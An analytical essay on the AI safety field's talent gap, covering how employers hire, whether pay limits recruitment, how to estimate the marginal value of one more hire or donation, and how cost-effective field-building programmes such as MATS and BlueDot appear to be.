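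Employers also disagree about what to look for. Some of those interviewed in 2026 put commitment first and expected new employees to learn the rest. Others put professional skill first, because they thought few people would accept the field's pay and uncertain prospects unless they cared about the work. Asking candidates about conferences or courses doesn't test either quality well, because it mainly shows who has already spent time in the community. Someone may care deeply about AI risk without yet knowing the field's vocabulary.

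### Outsiders and inside knowledge

Hiring through friends and colleagues shrinks the pool further. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, one reader agreed with the post and said their outreach had focused "very intensely" on organisers of effective altruism and AI safety groups. Employers who recruit mainly from such people will keep finding committed candidates with little experience.

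Zurek wrote that, apart from effective altruist organisers, there were "close to no pools" of people outside the AI safety community with field-building experience. When a reader questioned this, Zurek answered that such people exist but are hard to find, because they have no shared professional community and their job titles rarely include "fieldbuilding". Another commenter countered that environmental groups, trade unions, religious movements and voter registration campaigns employ tens of thousands of organisers, many of whom belong to networks that a recruiter could approach.

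The commenter is more convincing on whether these people can be found, since a recruiter could search for "community organiser" or write to the Sierra Club, an American environmental group with chapters in every state. It's less clear how well their skills would transfer. Someone who has built local chapters for a union could probably set up university groups, but might struggle to choose mentors for a research fellowship. Employers could find out by interviewing some of them.

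Prejudice may exclude other outsiders. A public health worker with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in government, said several people had told them that former officials were too rigid to work in AI safety. But public health staff often have to act quickly on poor information.

How much this matters depends on how long it takes to learn about AI safety. BlueDot Impact calls not knowing enough about it the biggest barrier for capable newcomers, and recommends its own free 30-hour course. Several employers in the 2026 interviews thought a good senior professional could learn enough for most non-research jobs in weeks, whereas professional judgement took years to develop. One had hired someone with no AI safety experience to work with outside institutions, and said they had learned quickly and made the organisation much more efficient.

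A former field-builder doubted that people could gain the necessary understanding of the field in weeks without a lot of personal mentoring. The commenter thought that an employer who hires someone without that understanding may later be unable to promote them. Lacking it might be acceptable in an accountant but not in a chief of staff, who will be making important decisions within months. Another organisation might also assume that the person understands the field and hire them for a role that doesn't suit them.

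Whether employers should insist on inside knowledge probably depends on the job. They have little reason to for hard ops, and the 2026 interviews suggest that some senior outsiders can learn enough for jobs that mainly involve dealing with other institutions. They have more reason to insist on it for field-builders and for anyone who stands in for a director. But nobody has published a comparison of how insiders and outsiders perform in the same kind of job, so employers mostly rely on their own impressions.

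### Would better pay help?

Pay might explain why so few experienced outsiders apply. According to BlueDot Impact, the organisations it spoke to had fewer than 50 staff and could not match the salaries of big technology companies. 80,000 Hours says pay in AI safety has risen and is often good for a non-profit, but people who have scaled organisations may earn more elsewhere. These general statements don't show whether any particular candidate turned down a job because of its salary.

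Some people think the pay is already too high, but their argument is weakest for the posts that AI safety employers find hardest to fill. In the discussion of *Jobs at EA-organizations are overpaid, here is why*, which is about effective altruist organisations in general, one commenter worried that such jobs offered better pay, better benefits and more impact, when one or two of these would attract enough people. The commenter accepted that this was less true of operations staff, who can move more easily to better-paid jobs elsewhere.

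Money also limits who can afford to prepare for a job. *Experience of a generalist transitioning into AI safety* (2026) describes six months in which a freelance web designer treated paid work "like a side project". The designer redesigned web pages for two AI safety organisations without pay, took a course and attended events, but had no paid contract in the field by June. One commenter concluded that there was too much supply and "not enough money and demand". That seems plausible here, since the organisations evidently wanted the work done, but they may have had money for a designer and accepted free help instead.

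Another reader of the same post, who was trying to hire generalists, doubted the common advice to write publicly about AI safety and thought candidates should show success in the kind of work they wanted to do. Paid contracts would let them do that. Several hiring managers told 80,000 Hours that short contracts were an underused, low-risk way for both sides to try each other out. If employers have money for such contracts but rarely offer them, their hiring methods are part of the problem.

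Higher salaries alone would not help an employer that insists on several years' experience in AI safety. It might do better to hire an experienced outsider and pay them while they learn. At a salary of $160,000 a year, three months of training would cost $40,000 in salary, which may be less than the employer would lose by leaving the post empty for half a year. The employer would also need a colleague with time to teach the new hire, and MATS Research found that many organisations lacked such people.

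### The missing hiring data

Vacancy counts can't show whether posts are hard to fill because of a shortage of people, a shortage of money or poor hiring. Zurek's 3,654 postings show which skills employers want, but not what they offered to pay or how long each post stayed open. Other records would be more useful, because each cause should leave a different pattern in them.

| What employers could record | Too few suitable people | Too little money | Poor hiring |
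|---|---|---|---|
| Result of raising the salary | The post stays open | Suitable people apply and accept | Suitable people apply but are still rejected |
| Why finalists turn down offers | They have similar offers within the field | The pay is too low | The process took too long or the job was unclear |
| What rejected applicants do next | Few succeed in similar jobs | Few succeed, because the best never applied | Many succeed in similar jobs |
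| How outsiders perform after a year | Worse than insiders | Well, but they cost more | As well as insiders, at similar pay |

If a higher salary fills the post, it also matters whether the employer could have afforded that salary from the start. Comparing finalists' salary demands with the employer's budget would help show this.

80,000 Hours' headhunters may already have some of this information. According to De Santis, in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles*, they ran 187 searches for 79 organisations in one recent quarter, using a database of more than 16,000 candidates, and had helped to place more than 40 people since 2025. These numbers suggest strong demand, but we can't calculate a success rate from them, because the searches and placements cover different periods and an employer may ask for several searches to fill one post. If the headhunters tracked each vacancy until somebody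 filled it or the employer gave up, and published the salary range and the main reasons for rejecting candidates, they could do more to settle the question than another survey of leaders.

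## How can the marginal value of one more hire or one more dollar be estimated?

Better hiring records could show why a post stays empty, but not how much good filling it would do. Someone choosing between two jobs, or between a job and a donation, needs to estimate marginal value, which is the good that one more person or dollar would add to what the field already does. An estimate of how much the whole field deserves can't replace this, although people sometimes use it that way.

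### The total budget and the next post

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Stanford economist Charles Jones estimates what the United States should spend to lower the chance that AI wipes out humanity. He starts from the $10 million value that US agencies place on a life when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country produces per person in a year.

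How much to spend then depends on how well the spending works. In Jones's baseline case, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction over about a decade, half of that risk is avoidable, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. The best budget is then 15.8 percent of GDP a year. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with other values. The best budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of the runs. But it was zero in 33.1 percent of them, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. Jones gives no weight to future generations in any of these calculations.

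One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford. That is about 200 times the roughly $1.5 billion that the main funders expected to spend on AI safety in 2026. In *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, Impatient_Longtermist (2025) made a similar comparison with 2024 spending and concluded that the field needed thousands of times more money. A commenter objected that charities in poor countries can save a life for about $5,000, so the same money might save far more people there. The poster agreed, but thought that Jones was addressing governments, which use the $10 million figure anyway.

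By Jones's approximation, the first dollar in his model's baseline case buys about three dollars' worth of safety for Americans already alive. But he assumes this effectiveness, and he treats all spending on AI risk as a single product, so in his model a dollar reduces the risk by the same amount whether it pays for an accountant, a lobbyist or computing. If one accepts these assumptions, the estimate is a reason to want a bigger budget, but it can't help a donor choose which post to fund next.

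### Logarithmic returns

A donor comparing areas of work needs to know how quickly returns fall as each area grows. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) proposes that the good done grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent in areas with many different one-off problems, such as a research field or a campaign for several related policies. This is because people tend to take the best and cheapest opportunities first. Under this rule, each doubling of the budget adds the same amount of good, whether from $10 million to $20 million or from $100 million to $200 million.

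In symbols, the value of an area is k × ln(S), where S is the spending and k stands for how important and tractable the work is. The value of the next dollar is the slope of that curve, k/S.

Suppose donors spend $50 million on one area and $200 million on another. If k is the same for both, a dollar added to the smaller area does four times as much good. If k is four times as high in the larger area, the next dollar does the same good in either. Donors do the most good under this rule when they divide their money in proportion to k. A small budget therefore doesn't by itself show that an area is neglected, because the work may be less important or harder.

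The evidence for the rule comes from outside AI safety. For example, the number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly in a straight line while research spending grew exponentially, as expected if returns are logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt admits that drug approvals may have slowed for other reasons, and calls the rule a first approximation. He expects returns to be higher than the rule implies when a field is very new and lower when it is nearly finished. He also cites a study of scientific fields that found logarithmic growth in mature fields but square-root growth in new ones. This difference matters for AI safety because the field is young. With square-root returns, a dollar in the $50 million area would be worth only twice as much as one in the $200 million area, instead of four times as much.

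The rule is also sensitive to errors in S. The former Center for AI Policy employee put direct advocacy's share of AI safety funding at between 1 and 15 percent. If k were the same for advocacy and everything else, the next dollar for advocacy would be worth 99 times as much as the next dollar for everything else at a 1 percent share, but only about six times as much at 15 percent. That range reflects uncertainty only about the budget, not about k.

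Another complication is that somebody else may do the work later. If a policy newsletter would find another funder next year, a grant today should get credit only for the extra year it gives readers. Cotton-Barratt makes the same point about research, and for this reason warns against using the average value of research.

### Thresholds, backlash and missing colleagues

Some projects need a minimum amount of money before they achieve much. The Center for AI Policy said it needed $900,000 to restart. Half of that would pay for three months, hardly long enough to rehire staff and get meetings with congressional offices again. The second $450,000 would probably do more good than the first, whereas with logarithmic returns the earliest money always does the most.

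Extra spending can also do harm, which k/S cannot represent because it stays positive however large the budget gets. If Leicht is right that heavy spending by a few safety groups could unite their opponents, the next dollar for those groups might have a negative value.

The rule also treats each area separately, although some kinds of work depend on others. Suppose an operations manager can support five researchers, and a researcher without support gets nothing done. An institute with 15 researchers and two managers would gain nothing from a 16th researcher, but a third manager would let the five unsupported researchers work. A fourth manager would then add nothing until the institute hired more researchers.

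Real institutes are less rigid, because researchers can book their own flights. Economists often describe such cases with a formula in which each input still helps when the other is scarce, but helps less. For example, output might equal R^0.8 × O^0.2, where R is the number of researchers and O the number of operations staff. One more operations hire is then worth R/(4 × O) times as much as one more researcher. With 40 researchers and 5 operations staff, the operations hire is worth twice as much as the researcher. With 10 operations staff the two are worth the same, and with 20 the researcher is worth twice as much.

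The exponents here are invented, and nobody seems to have estimated them for AI safety. But any such formula implies that the value of operations work relative to research isn't fixed. A career guide's claim that operations is a bottleneck may be true of an institute with five operations staff but no longer true of it two years later.

### The value of a hire

For a single post, it is usually better to estimate the hire's effect directly:

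Value of the hire = output with the person − output without them − value of what they would have done elsewhere

"Output without them" means what the employer would achieve with the runner-up or, if it would hire nobody else, with the post empty. Suppose a head of operations would save her colleagues enough time to give an institute three extra researcher-years. If the post would otherwise stay empty, the gain is 3 researcher-years. If the runner-up would have achieved 80 percent as much, the gain is 3 − 2.4, or 0.6 researcher-years.

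She may not know which of these would happen. If she thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the post would stay empty, her expected gain is 0.4 × 3 plus 0.6 × 0.6, or 1.56 researcher-years. She then subtracts what she would have added in her next-best option. If that is half a researcher-year at another organisation, 1.06 remains. The half-year must already exclude what her replacement there would add, or she will overstate the value of her current job.

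Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do a job as well. 80,000 Hours once gave it too much weight, sometimes suggesting that a person's direct impact in a job was typically near zero because someone else would have taken it. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours apologised for this and worried that it had put people off jobs at high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours itself. An employer may not find anyone else at the same salary, and the best candidate may be much better than the next. Even someone who adds only half of what they appear to add may do a lot of good.

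*Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey* (Moss and Sleegers, 2025) asked 25 people at a meeting for organisations that support the effective altruism movement how much money would compensate an employer for hiring its second choice instead of its first, or for leaving the post empty. The earlier 80,000 Hours surveys also asked respondents to answer with a sum of money.

| Average answer | Junior post | Senior post |
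|---|---|---|
| First choice instead of runner-up | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Hire instead of an empty post | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |

For both kinds of post, the figure in the first row is a little under a third of the figure in the second, so the runner-up would provide roughly two-thirds of the value. If that were true of the head of operations, she would add about 0.9 researcher-years more than the runner-up, instead of 0.6.

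These figures support only a rough guess. Respondents had 30 minutes for the whole survey, some found the questions too hard, and their valuations typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The questions were also not specific to AI safety posts. An employer may be too sure of its ranking, since a different work test might have put the runner-up first. But Moss and Sleegers point out that the median value of a junior runner-up, $95,000, might barely cover the cost of hiring. Some employers may therefore be right to leave a junior post empty when their first choice says no.

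### What happens to the runner-up?

If the runner-up for the operations job goes to another safety organisation and adds half a researcher-year there, the person who took the job should count that half-year as part of their own impact too. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* argues that a series of such moves may end with somebody filling a post that would have stayed empty. In that case, even a highly replaceable person adds roughly one more worker to the field. But the series may also end with somebody taking a job outside AI safety, as some applicants rejected by AI safety employers presumably do.

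The runner-up may also have different priorities. *Replaceability with differing priorities* points out that someone who takes a job from an equally suitable candidate may mostly help the causes that candidate prefers. For example, if an AI policy researcher displaces someone who then goes to work on animal welfare, most of the gain goes to animals.

Employers could do the same calculation, as *Altruistic organizations should consider counterfactuals* recommends. Suppose one finalist would add 3 researcher-years if hired, or 1.5 at another safety group if rejected. The other would add 2.4 if hired, or manage a supermarket if rejected. Hiring the stronger finalist produces 3 researcher-years in total, and hiring the weaker one produces 3.9. This is a good argument for recruiting outside the field, but applying it strictly would be unwise because candidates would learn to hide their commitment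 to AI safety, and employers rarely know what a rejected finalist will do.

### Who gets the credit?

Field-building groups and charity evaluators often claim a multiplier effect, for example that each dollar they spend produces $6 of value elsewhere. Even if each claim is true individually, the claimed amounts can add up to more than the total value produced.

Suppose a graduate takes a course, gets career advice, completes a fellowship, and then gets a job worth $300,000 to the field. Each programme spent $50,000 on her, and she needed all three to get the job. Each can correctly report a counterfactual impact of $300,000, or $6 for every dollar it spent. A donor who adds up the reports will think the programmes produced $900,000, but together they spent $150,000 to produce $300,000, or $2 for every dollar. *Triple counting impact in EA* (Joey, 2018) compares this problem to the World Health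 Organization's statistics in the 1990s, when separate groups using different methods could count one death two or three times.

*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* explains why this is not a contradiction. Each organisation's counterfactual impact measures what would change if that organisation alone dropped out. Adding up these impacts doesn't give the effect of all the organisations dropping out together.

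The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, divides a result into shares that add up to the total. Each participant's share is the average of what they add on joining, taken over every possible order of joining. Suppose a project worth 10 needs both a funder and an organiser. Each has a counterfactual impact of 10. Whoever joins first adds nothing and whoever joins second adds 10, so averaging over the two orders gives each of them a share of 5.

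Counterfactual impacts can also add up to too little. If a second funder would have paid for the same project, neither funder makes a difference alone, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero. The three participants can now join in six possible orders, and the Shapley values are about 6.7 for the organiser and 1.7 for each funder. The organiser gets more because nobody could have replaced her.

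The right measure depends on whether other people's choices are still open. Suppose the organiser has already committed to the project, and the funder could spend the same money on something else worth 6. She should fund the project, because the world gains 10 instead of 6. If she compared 6 with her Shapley share of 5, she would choose the alternative, and the world would gain 4 less. She could avoid this mistake by treating the organiser's commitment as fixed, because the project's full value would then depend on her.

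Suppose neither has committed, and the organiser also has a separate project worth 6. If each expects the other to join the shared project, each compares 10 with 6 and joins. Together they produce 10, but they could have produced 12 by working separately. If each had compared 6 with a Shapley share of 5, both would have chosen their separate projects. *Counterfactual credit assignment* describes a similar case, in which two people who each try to save as many chickens as possible end up saving three when they could have saved four.

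If the funder and organiser can talk, they can compare 10 with 12 and need neither measure. Shapley values are more useful afterwards, when a donor wants to judge several groups that all claim the same success. But calculating them requires estimating what every combination of participants would have achieved without the others, and ten organisations have more than 1,000 combinations. A group that deserves a large share of the credit for past work also may not have a good use for another dollar.

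### Taking the job or donating

Comparing a job with earning to give requires expressing both in the same unit. Suppose the candidate for head of operations could instead keep her well-paid job and give the institute $100,000 a year. If a researcher-year costs $250,000, each year's donation would pay for 0.4 researcher-years.

Other donors might have given that money anyway. Todd (2018), in *Doing good together*, warns against ignoring these donors, but also against treating her donation as worthless because of them, since filling a charity's funding gap frees them to support something else. If their next choice is 80 percent as good, her donation is worth 0.32 researcher-years.

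She should also count her salary as a cost. If the post stayed empty, the institute could spend her $150,000 salary on 0.6 of a researcher-year instead. If it hired the runner-up at the same salary, it would save nothing. Each figure below is in researcher-years, for one year of work.

| | Post would stay empty | Runner-up would achieve 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from taking the job | 3.00 | 0.60 |
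| Salary the institute would have saved | −0.60 | 0 |
| Donation she gives up | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| Net gain from taking the job | 2.08 | 0.28 |

Under these assumptions she should take the job either way, but the margin is small if there is a good runner-up. If the runner-up would achieve more than about 89 percent as much as she would, she does more good by donating, unless the runner-up would do something useful elsewhere if not hired. To match the value of taking the job, she would have to donate $187,500 a year if the runner-up in the table would otherwise fill it, or $750,000 a year if it would otherwise stay empty.

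Donations have some advantages that the table leaves out. 80,000 Hours notes that few people give away 30 percent or more of their income, so probably nobody else would have donated that money. A donor can also switch causes when circumstances change, while an operations manager who has spent three years learning about AI safety can't switch to biosecurity as easily. But 80,000 Hours thinks people shouldn't excuse a harmful job by saying that someone else would have done it, so the calculation should include any harm the well-paid job does.

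The survey of employers allows a rough check. If a senior hire is worth $455,278 more than the runner-up and stays for three years, the difference is about $152,000 a year. A candidate who would otherwise donate $50,000 a year should probably take the job, and one who would donate $500,000 a year should probably keep earning and donating. The answer is unclear for someone in between, especially because the survey question didn't specify how long the hire would stay.

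### Which inputs are guesses?

The salary and the planned donation are usually known. The candidate may have a fair idea of her alternatives, and the employer knows something about the runner-up. The number of researcher-years she would enable is mostly a guess, because nobody can observe the same year at the institute both with and without her. If that number is plausibly between one and six, and the runner-up might achieve 60 to 95 percent as much, hiring her instead of the runner-up could add anywhere from 0.05 to 2.4 researcher-years.

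If both the job and the donation produce more research, she can compare them in researcher-years without knowing how much a researcher-year reduces the risk from AI, since the same unknown number applies to both. To compare a lobbying job with a donation to a research group, she would need that number and a similar one for lobbying. Models that use research-years to compare training programmes have the same limitation.

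In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked whether anyone publishes estimates for AI safety charities like GiveWell's for global health. Michael Dickens replied that anyone making such estimates would have to invent numbers for very uncertain inputs, and that changing those numbers would radically change the results. He still thought people should do more of this work. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy added that estimates go out of date quickly, because an organisation with good contacts in one political party may become much less useful after an election. Neel Nanda suggested stating the assumptions behind an estimate first, so that readers who share them can use the results.

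Some funders make private estimates. A staff member at Longview said the organization uses them when advising people who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety. Austin Chen of Manifund thought large funders had little reason to publish theirs, since they would get money either way and might offend people in a small field. By April 2026 he had co-written one public analysis, of YouTube channels about AI safety, and Manifund was not preparing any others.

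A candidate can improve at least one of her guesses by asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire her, as 80,000 Hours suggests. Employers have a reason to flatter someone they want, so it helps to ask specifically whether they would make the runner-up an offer or start the search again.

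## What do field-building programmes achieve for their cost?

There is nobody to ask what would have happened without a training programme, as there is with a job candidate, and most of a programme's graduates were already interested in AI safety when they applied.

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published cost-effectiveness models of seven programmes for students and professional researchers. It had commissioned them to help it choose between such programmes, and warned that it didn't necessarily endorse every number. The models are now mainly of historical interest, because the field was much smaller when the programmes ran. But their assumptions are unusually explicit, so readers can see which ones matter most.

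### Counting research-years

The models measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is 2,000 hours of work on adversarial robustness, done now by a machine learning research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. Adversarial robustness research aims to stop people from fooling AI systems with specially designed inputs.

Other work counts for more or less than this. A professor's hour counts as ten scientist-hours, and an hour from an engineer or a PhD student as a tenth of one. Research on trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in an AI model, counts as ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Future work loses value because the person may leave AI and because the models discount research by 20 percent for each year of delay. In words, the formula is:

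QARYs per participant = job weight × ability × the total over 60 years of (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI)

The benefit of a programme is this figure with the programme minus the same figure without it, added up over all participants.

In the modellers' simplest student example, a $200,000 programme takes ten undergraduates who will graduate in two years and could then work for 58 years. Each has a 2 percent chance of becoming a research scientist, and the programme leads those who do to work on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. Before any discounting, each student is expected to produce 0.02 × 58, or 1.16, quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). The ten together are expected to produce 11.6, which is 58 QARYs per $1 million.

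Adding only the 20 percent discount shrinks those 58 years to the equivalent of about 2.9 years, and the result falls to about 2.9 QARYs per $1 million. The modellers defended the discount by arguing that new research areas often grow exponentially, so people who join early have much more influence. They thought even 30 percent was plausible. But they acknowledged that others expect the most useful research to depend on more advanced AI models than exist today.

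The discount rate applied to future research largely decides whether programmes for students or for professionals look better. A third-year undergraduate might be finishing a PhD in eight years. At a 20 percent annual discount, it would take about six research-years at that point to match one today. For someone who thinks research becomes 20 percent more valuable each year, it would take only 0.23 of a research-year.

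### Seven programmes and two baselines

The modellers compared the programmes with paying a researcher to switch from an irrelevant topic to trojans. Two of the events took place at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, ten days for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
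| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Safety workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Safety social at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Baseline: a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Baseline: a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

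The Atlas Fellowship did badly because it cost so much per student and its students were so young. The modellers put its benefit at 3,100 QARYs before adjusting for productivity, career changes and time, and at 43 afterwards. Its organisers had been too busy to discuss the inputs, so the modellers tried to err on the side of optimism.

The social did well mainly because it cost about $15 per person and attracted many professors. But nobody could spend $1 million on it, because only a limited number of people at a conference have a free evening. The Center for AI Safety expected socials to scale much less well than workshops or prizes, and did not conclude that it should stop running its other programmes. The figure of 29,000 is an average return on $5,200, so a donor can learn very little from it about the marginal value of another $100,000.

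### Where the numbers came from

To estimate how each programme changed its participants' research, the modellers asked people who had run it what participants had worked on before and afterwards. They adjusted the answers to make them consistent. The Center for AI Safety called this "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter" and recommended comparing participants' research records with those of a control group. It also thought that two plausible views about which topics matter could produce results that differ by a factor of more than 1,000.

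One reader of the code for the social found that the modellers had assumed a 25 percent rise in the average relevance of attendees' research. This came to about half a QARY per person, which seemed a lot for one event. Even so, the social would be a better use of money than funding a scientist unless the modellers had overestimated its effect by a factor of about 170. At that point each attendee would be adding only about six hours of standard research. It's easy to believe that a good conversation could add that much, but nobody checked whether the conversations at the social did.

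A reader on LessWrong also asked where the estimates of changed minds came from. One of the modellers explained the method and argued that the ranking depended more on other inputs. The assumed effects on people's research differed between programmes by a factor of about two, while the cost per participant differed by a factor of about 20 and the average job weight by about seven. The reader replied that the ranking would change if workshops actually changed 100 times as many minds as socials. That seems right. The people who supplied the assumed effects thought they differed little between programmes, and readers had no way to test that judgement.

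Others asked about the weights for ability and type of job. The modellers replied that counting an average scientist as ten new PhDs was broadly in line with how hard it is to become a scientist, and that scientists probably have more than ten times as many citations. However, scientists have also had longer to collect citations. The ability weights matter just as much. The modellers assumed that the baseline scientist is ten times as able as the average researcher, but that the conference attendees are only average. If the scientist were average too, the baseline would fall from 170 to 17 QARYs per $1 million, slightly below the summer course.

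The models also count only technical research. The Center for AI Safety acknowledged that they implicitly assign no value to work by politicians, lobbyists or military leaders. If a member of the student group becomes a policy adviser, the group gets no credit, and her choice counts as a loss if she would otherwise have done useful research. A course that trained only chiefs of staff would score zero, however well it trained them. As one remedy, the Center suggested a fixed exchange rate between QARYs and other kinds of benefit, but any such rate would be another guess.

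### What graduates do afterwards

Newer evidence is mostly counts of where former participants work. In a post inviting people to apply, MATS, a 12-week research programme, says that 80 percent of its alumni who finished before 2025 are working on AI safety or security, and that 10 percent co-founded start-ups in the field that are still active.

"Working on AI safety" can mean a job at a safety organisation or independent research. Of the 36 people who stayed on for an extension of MATS's spring 2024 programme, 61 percent were working on safety full time within five months. Only 6 percent were at technical safety organisations, while 33 percent were doing independent research. Another 17 percent had not found employment by December, though some of them may have since.

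Chris Clay looked up 647 alumni of nine late-stage fellowships and also found that around 80 percent had stayed in AI safety. He worked quickly, with help from AI tools and no formal definition of a safety job. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* adds that short or remote programmes may do worse than MATS, whose prestige helps its fellows find work.

BlueDot Impact's courses are shorter and reach many more people. BlueDot says on its website that 25 percent of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months. According to 80,000 Hours, BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000, or about 14 percent, now work full time on AI safety. The two percentages could both be right, because the lower one includes people who never finished a course and "impactful roles" may include jobs outside AI safety.

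In October 2026 Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact estimated that two to three thousand people work full time on making AI go well. If that is right, and about 1,000 of them took BlueDot's courses, BlueDot has taught between a third and a half of the field. This is possible because its courses are a common first step for people who have already decided to enter, but for the same reason BlueDot shouldn't be credited with all 1,000 careers. 80,000 Hours calculates that if the courses made each of those people about 10 percent more likely to join, which is an illustrative figure rather than a measured one, they account for nearly 100 careers.

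Alumni's own accounts of what difference a programme made are slightly better evidence. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) discusses a survey of MATS alumni, in which 78 percent of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Only 46 percent of alumni responded, and combining the two answers makes the effect look more certain than it is. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says that his organisation would not exist without MATS. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, another research group, thinks that something like his agenda would have appeared anyway, but more than a year later. These accounts deserve some weight because founders know their own plans well, but neither man can know whom he would have met without MATS.

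Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in the field, and 80,000 Hours reports that over 60 percent named a particular field-building project among the most important factors in their choice of path. Because the survey covered only people in the field, it left out anyone who took a course and then gave up on AI safety. Someone may also call a course important when they would have read the same material and applied for the same jobs without it.

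### The cost of one more entrant

Suppose a fellowship costs $1 million and 40 of its 50 participants go on to work in AI safety. Dividing the cost by 40 gives $25,000 per entrant. But if 30 of those 40 would have entered anyway, the fellowship added only ten people, at a cost of $100,000 each.

The organisers can count the 40 people who entered the field, but they have to estimate the 30 who would have entered anyway, and a small error in that estimate can greatly change the cost per added entrant. With the same 80 percent placement rate, that cost doubles to $200,000 if 35 would have entered anyway, and falls to $50,000 if only 20 would have.

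The other 30 participants may still have benefited. If the fellowship helped each of them start work six months earlier, it added 15 person-years of work. If the ten added entrants each stay for five years, they contribute another 50, for a total of 65 person-years at about $15,400 each. Ryan Kidd of MATS says in his reply to Thomas-Walters that the programme's main aim is to get people into safety careers sooner. Among alumni surveyed by MATS, 10 percent said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14 percent said by one to six months.

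BlueDot's founders tried to estimate how many people entered AI safety because of the alignment course they ran in 2022. They had admitted 342 people at a cost of £440 each, or about £150,000 in total. Judging from the applications, they thought 18 of the students were already working on AI safety. By early 2024 they counted 123, using an alumni survey and whatever they could find online. That is an increase of 105 people, at a cost of about £1,400 per person. But 85 of the 105 had already wanted to work in the field. The organisers thought that most of the other 20 would not have entered without the course. If all 20 entered because of it, the cost was about £7,500 per person.

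This is a better estimate than a placement rate because it uses what people said about their plans before the course. It could still be too high, because public interest in AI grew rapidly between 2022 and 2024 and some of the 20 might have changed their minds anyway, or too low, because some of the 85 might never have acted on their plans without help. Many students probably also went on to other programmes, each of which could claim credit for the same people. In Clay's data, more than a fifth of alumni had taken part in at least one other fellowship.

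### Accepted and narrowly rejected applicants

Competitive programmes could learn more about what they achieve by tracking the applicants they reject. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist with no stake in any of the programmes, audited 17 AI safety talent programmes and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group. Only two gave the response rate for the survey they based their claims on. Kairos, which supports student groups, had just raised $50 million based on what it called a "shallow retrospective" of around 80 people.

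AI Safety Camp was the only one of the 17 to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. Arb Research, which carried it out, warned that the camp attracted people already interested in AI safety. Those who became much more involved afterwards might therefore have done so anyway. Kidd thinks the camp commissioned the assessment because it was having trouble raising money. He says Coefficient has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but never published the results.

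Thomas-Walters recommends a method called regression discontinuity. Suppose a fellowship scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone with at least 80. People who scored 79 are probably about as good as people who scored 81. If 75 percent of those just above the line work in AI safety 18 months later, compared with 60 percent of those just below it, the fellowship probably accounts for the 15-point difference.

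The method depends on scores being unreliable near the cutoff, and some evidence suggests that they are. A senior researcher rated the promise of 60 junior researchers on a ten-point scale, then rated them again later. The changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points, and one of the two strongest performers had originally been rated "below average". Programmes already have the scores and could find most people's jobs and publications online, but they would need consent or another legal basis to use old applications this way.

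The main difficulty is sample size. With 60 people on each side of the line, a result of 80 percent against 60 percent would have a margin of error of about 16 points, so the true effect might be anywhere from 4 to 36 points. If ten programmes of that size combined their data, the margin would shrink to about 5 points, but they would have to agree on what counts as a safety job before looking at the results.

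Some rejected applicants also apply again. In MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of about 2,200 applicants to one 2026 cohort said they had applied before. Some people just below the acceptance cutoff will get in a year later or join another fellowship. Comparing them with people just above it would then show the effect of being accepted this time, which may be smaller than the effect of the training itself.

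One commenter on the audit suggested that MATS admit people at random from its best applicants for one round. Kidd objected that time was short, and that giving the best mentors slightly weaker fellows could do serious damage. If he is right about the timing, that is a reasonable objection to a randomised trial, but not to a study of past applicants, which wouldn't change who gets in. He also rightly said that a job or a publication is a poor measure of whether someone reduced the risk from AI. But programmes already advertise their fellows' jobs and publications as evidence of success, so they should be willing to compare them with those of rejected applicants.

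### Many fellows, few mentors

Even a perfect comparison of applicants would not show whether one more entrant adds to the work done, because that also depends on whether the employer would otherwise have found somebody equally good, as Thomas-Walters points out. None of the 17 programmes has published anything on this.

Between 2,000 and 2,500 people are expected to finish research fellowships in 2026, which is roughly Erwan's estimate of how many people work full-time in the entire field. They can't all find supervised research jobs unless employers expand very quickly. Rapid expansion is difficult because each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before quality falls, according to MATS's interviews. A few larger organisations had the supervisors but not the permission to create new posts.

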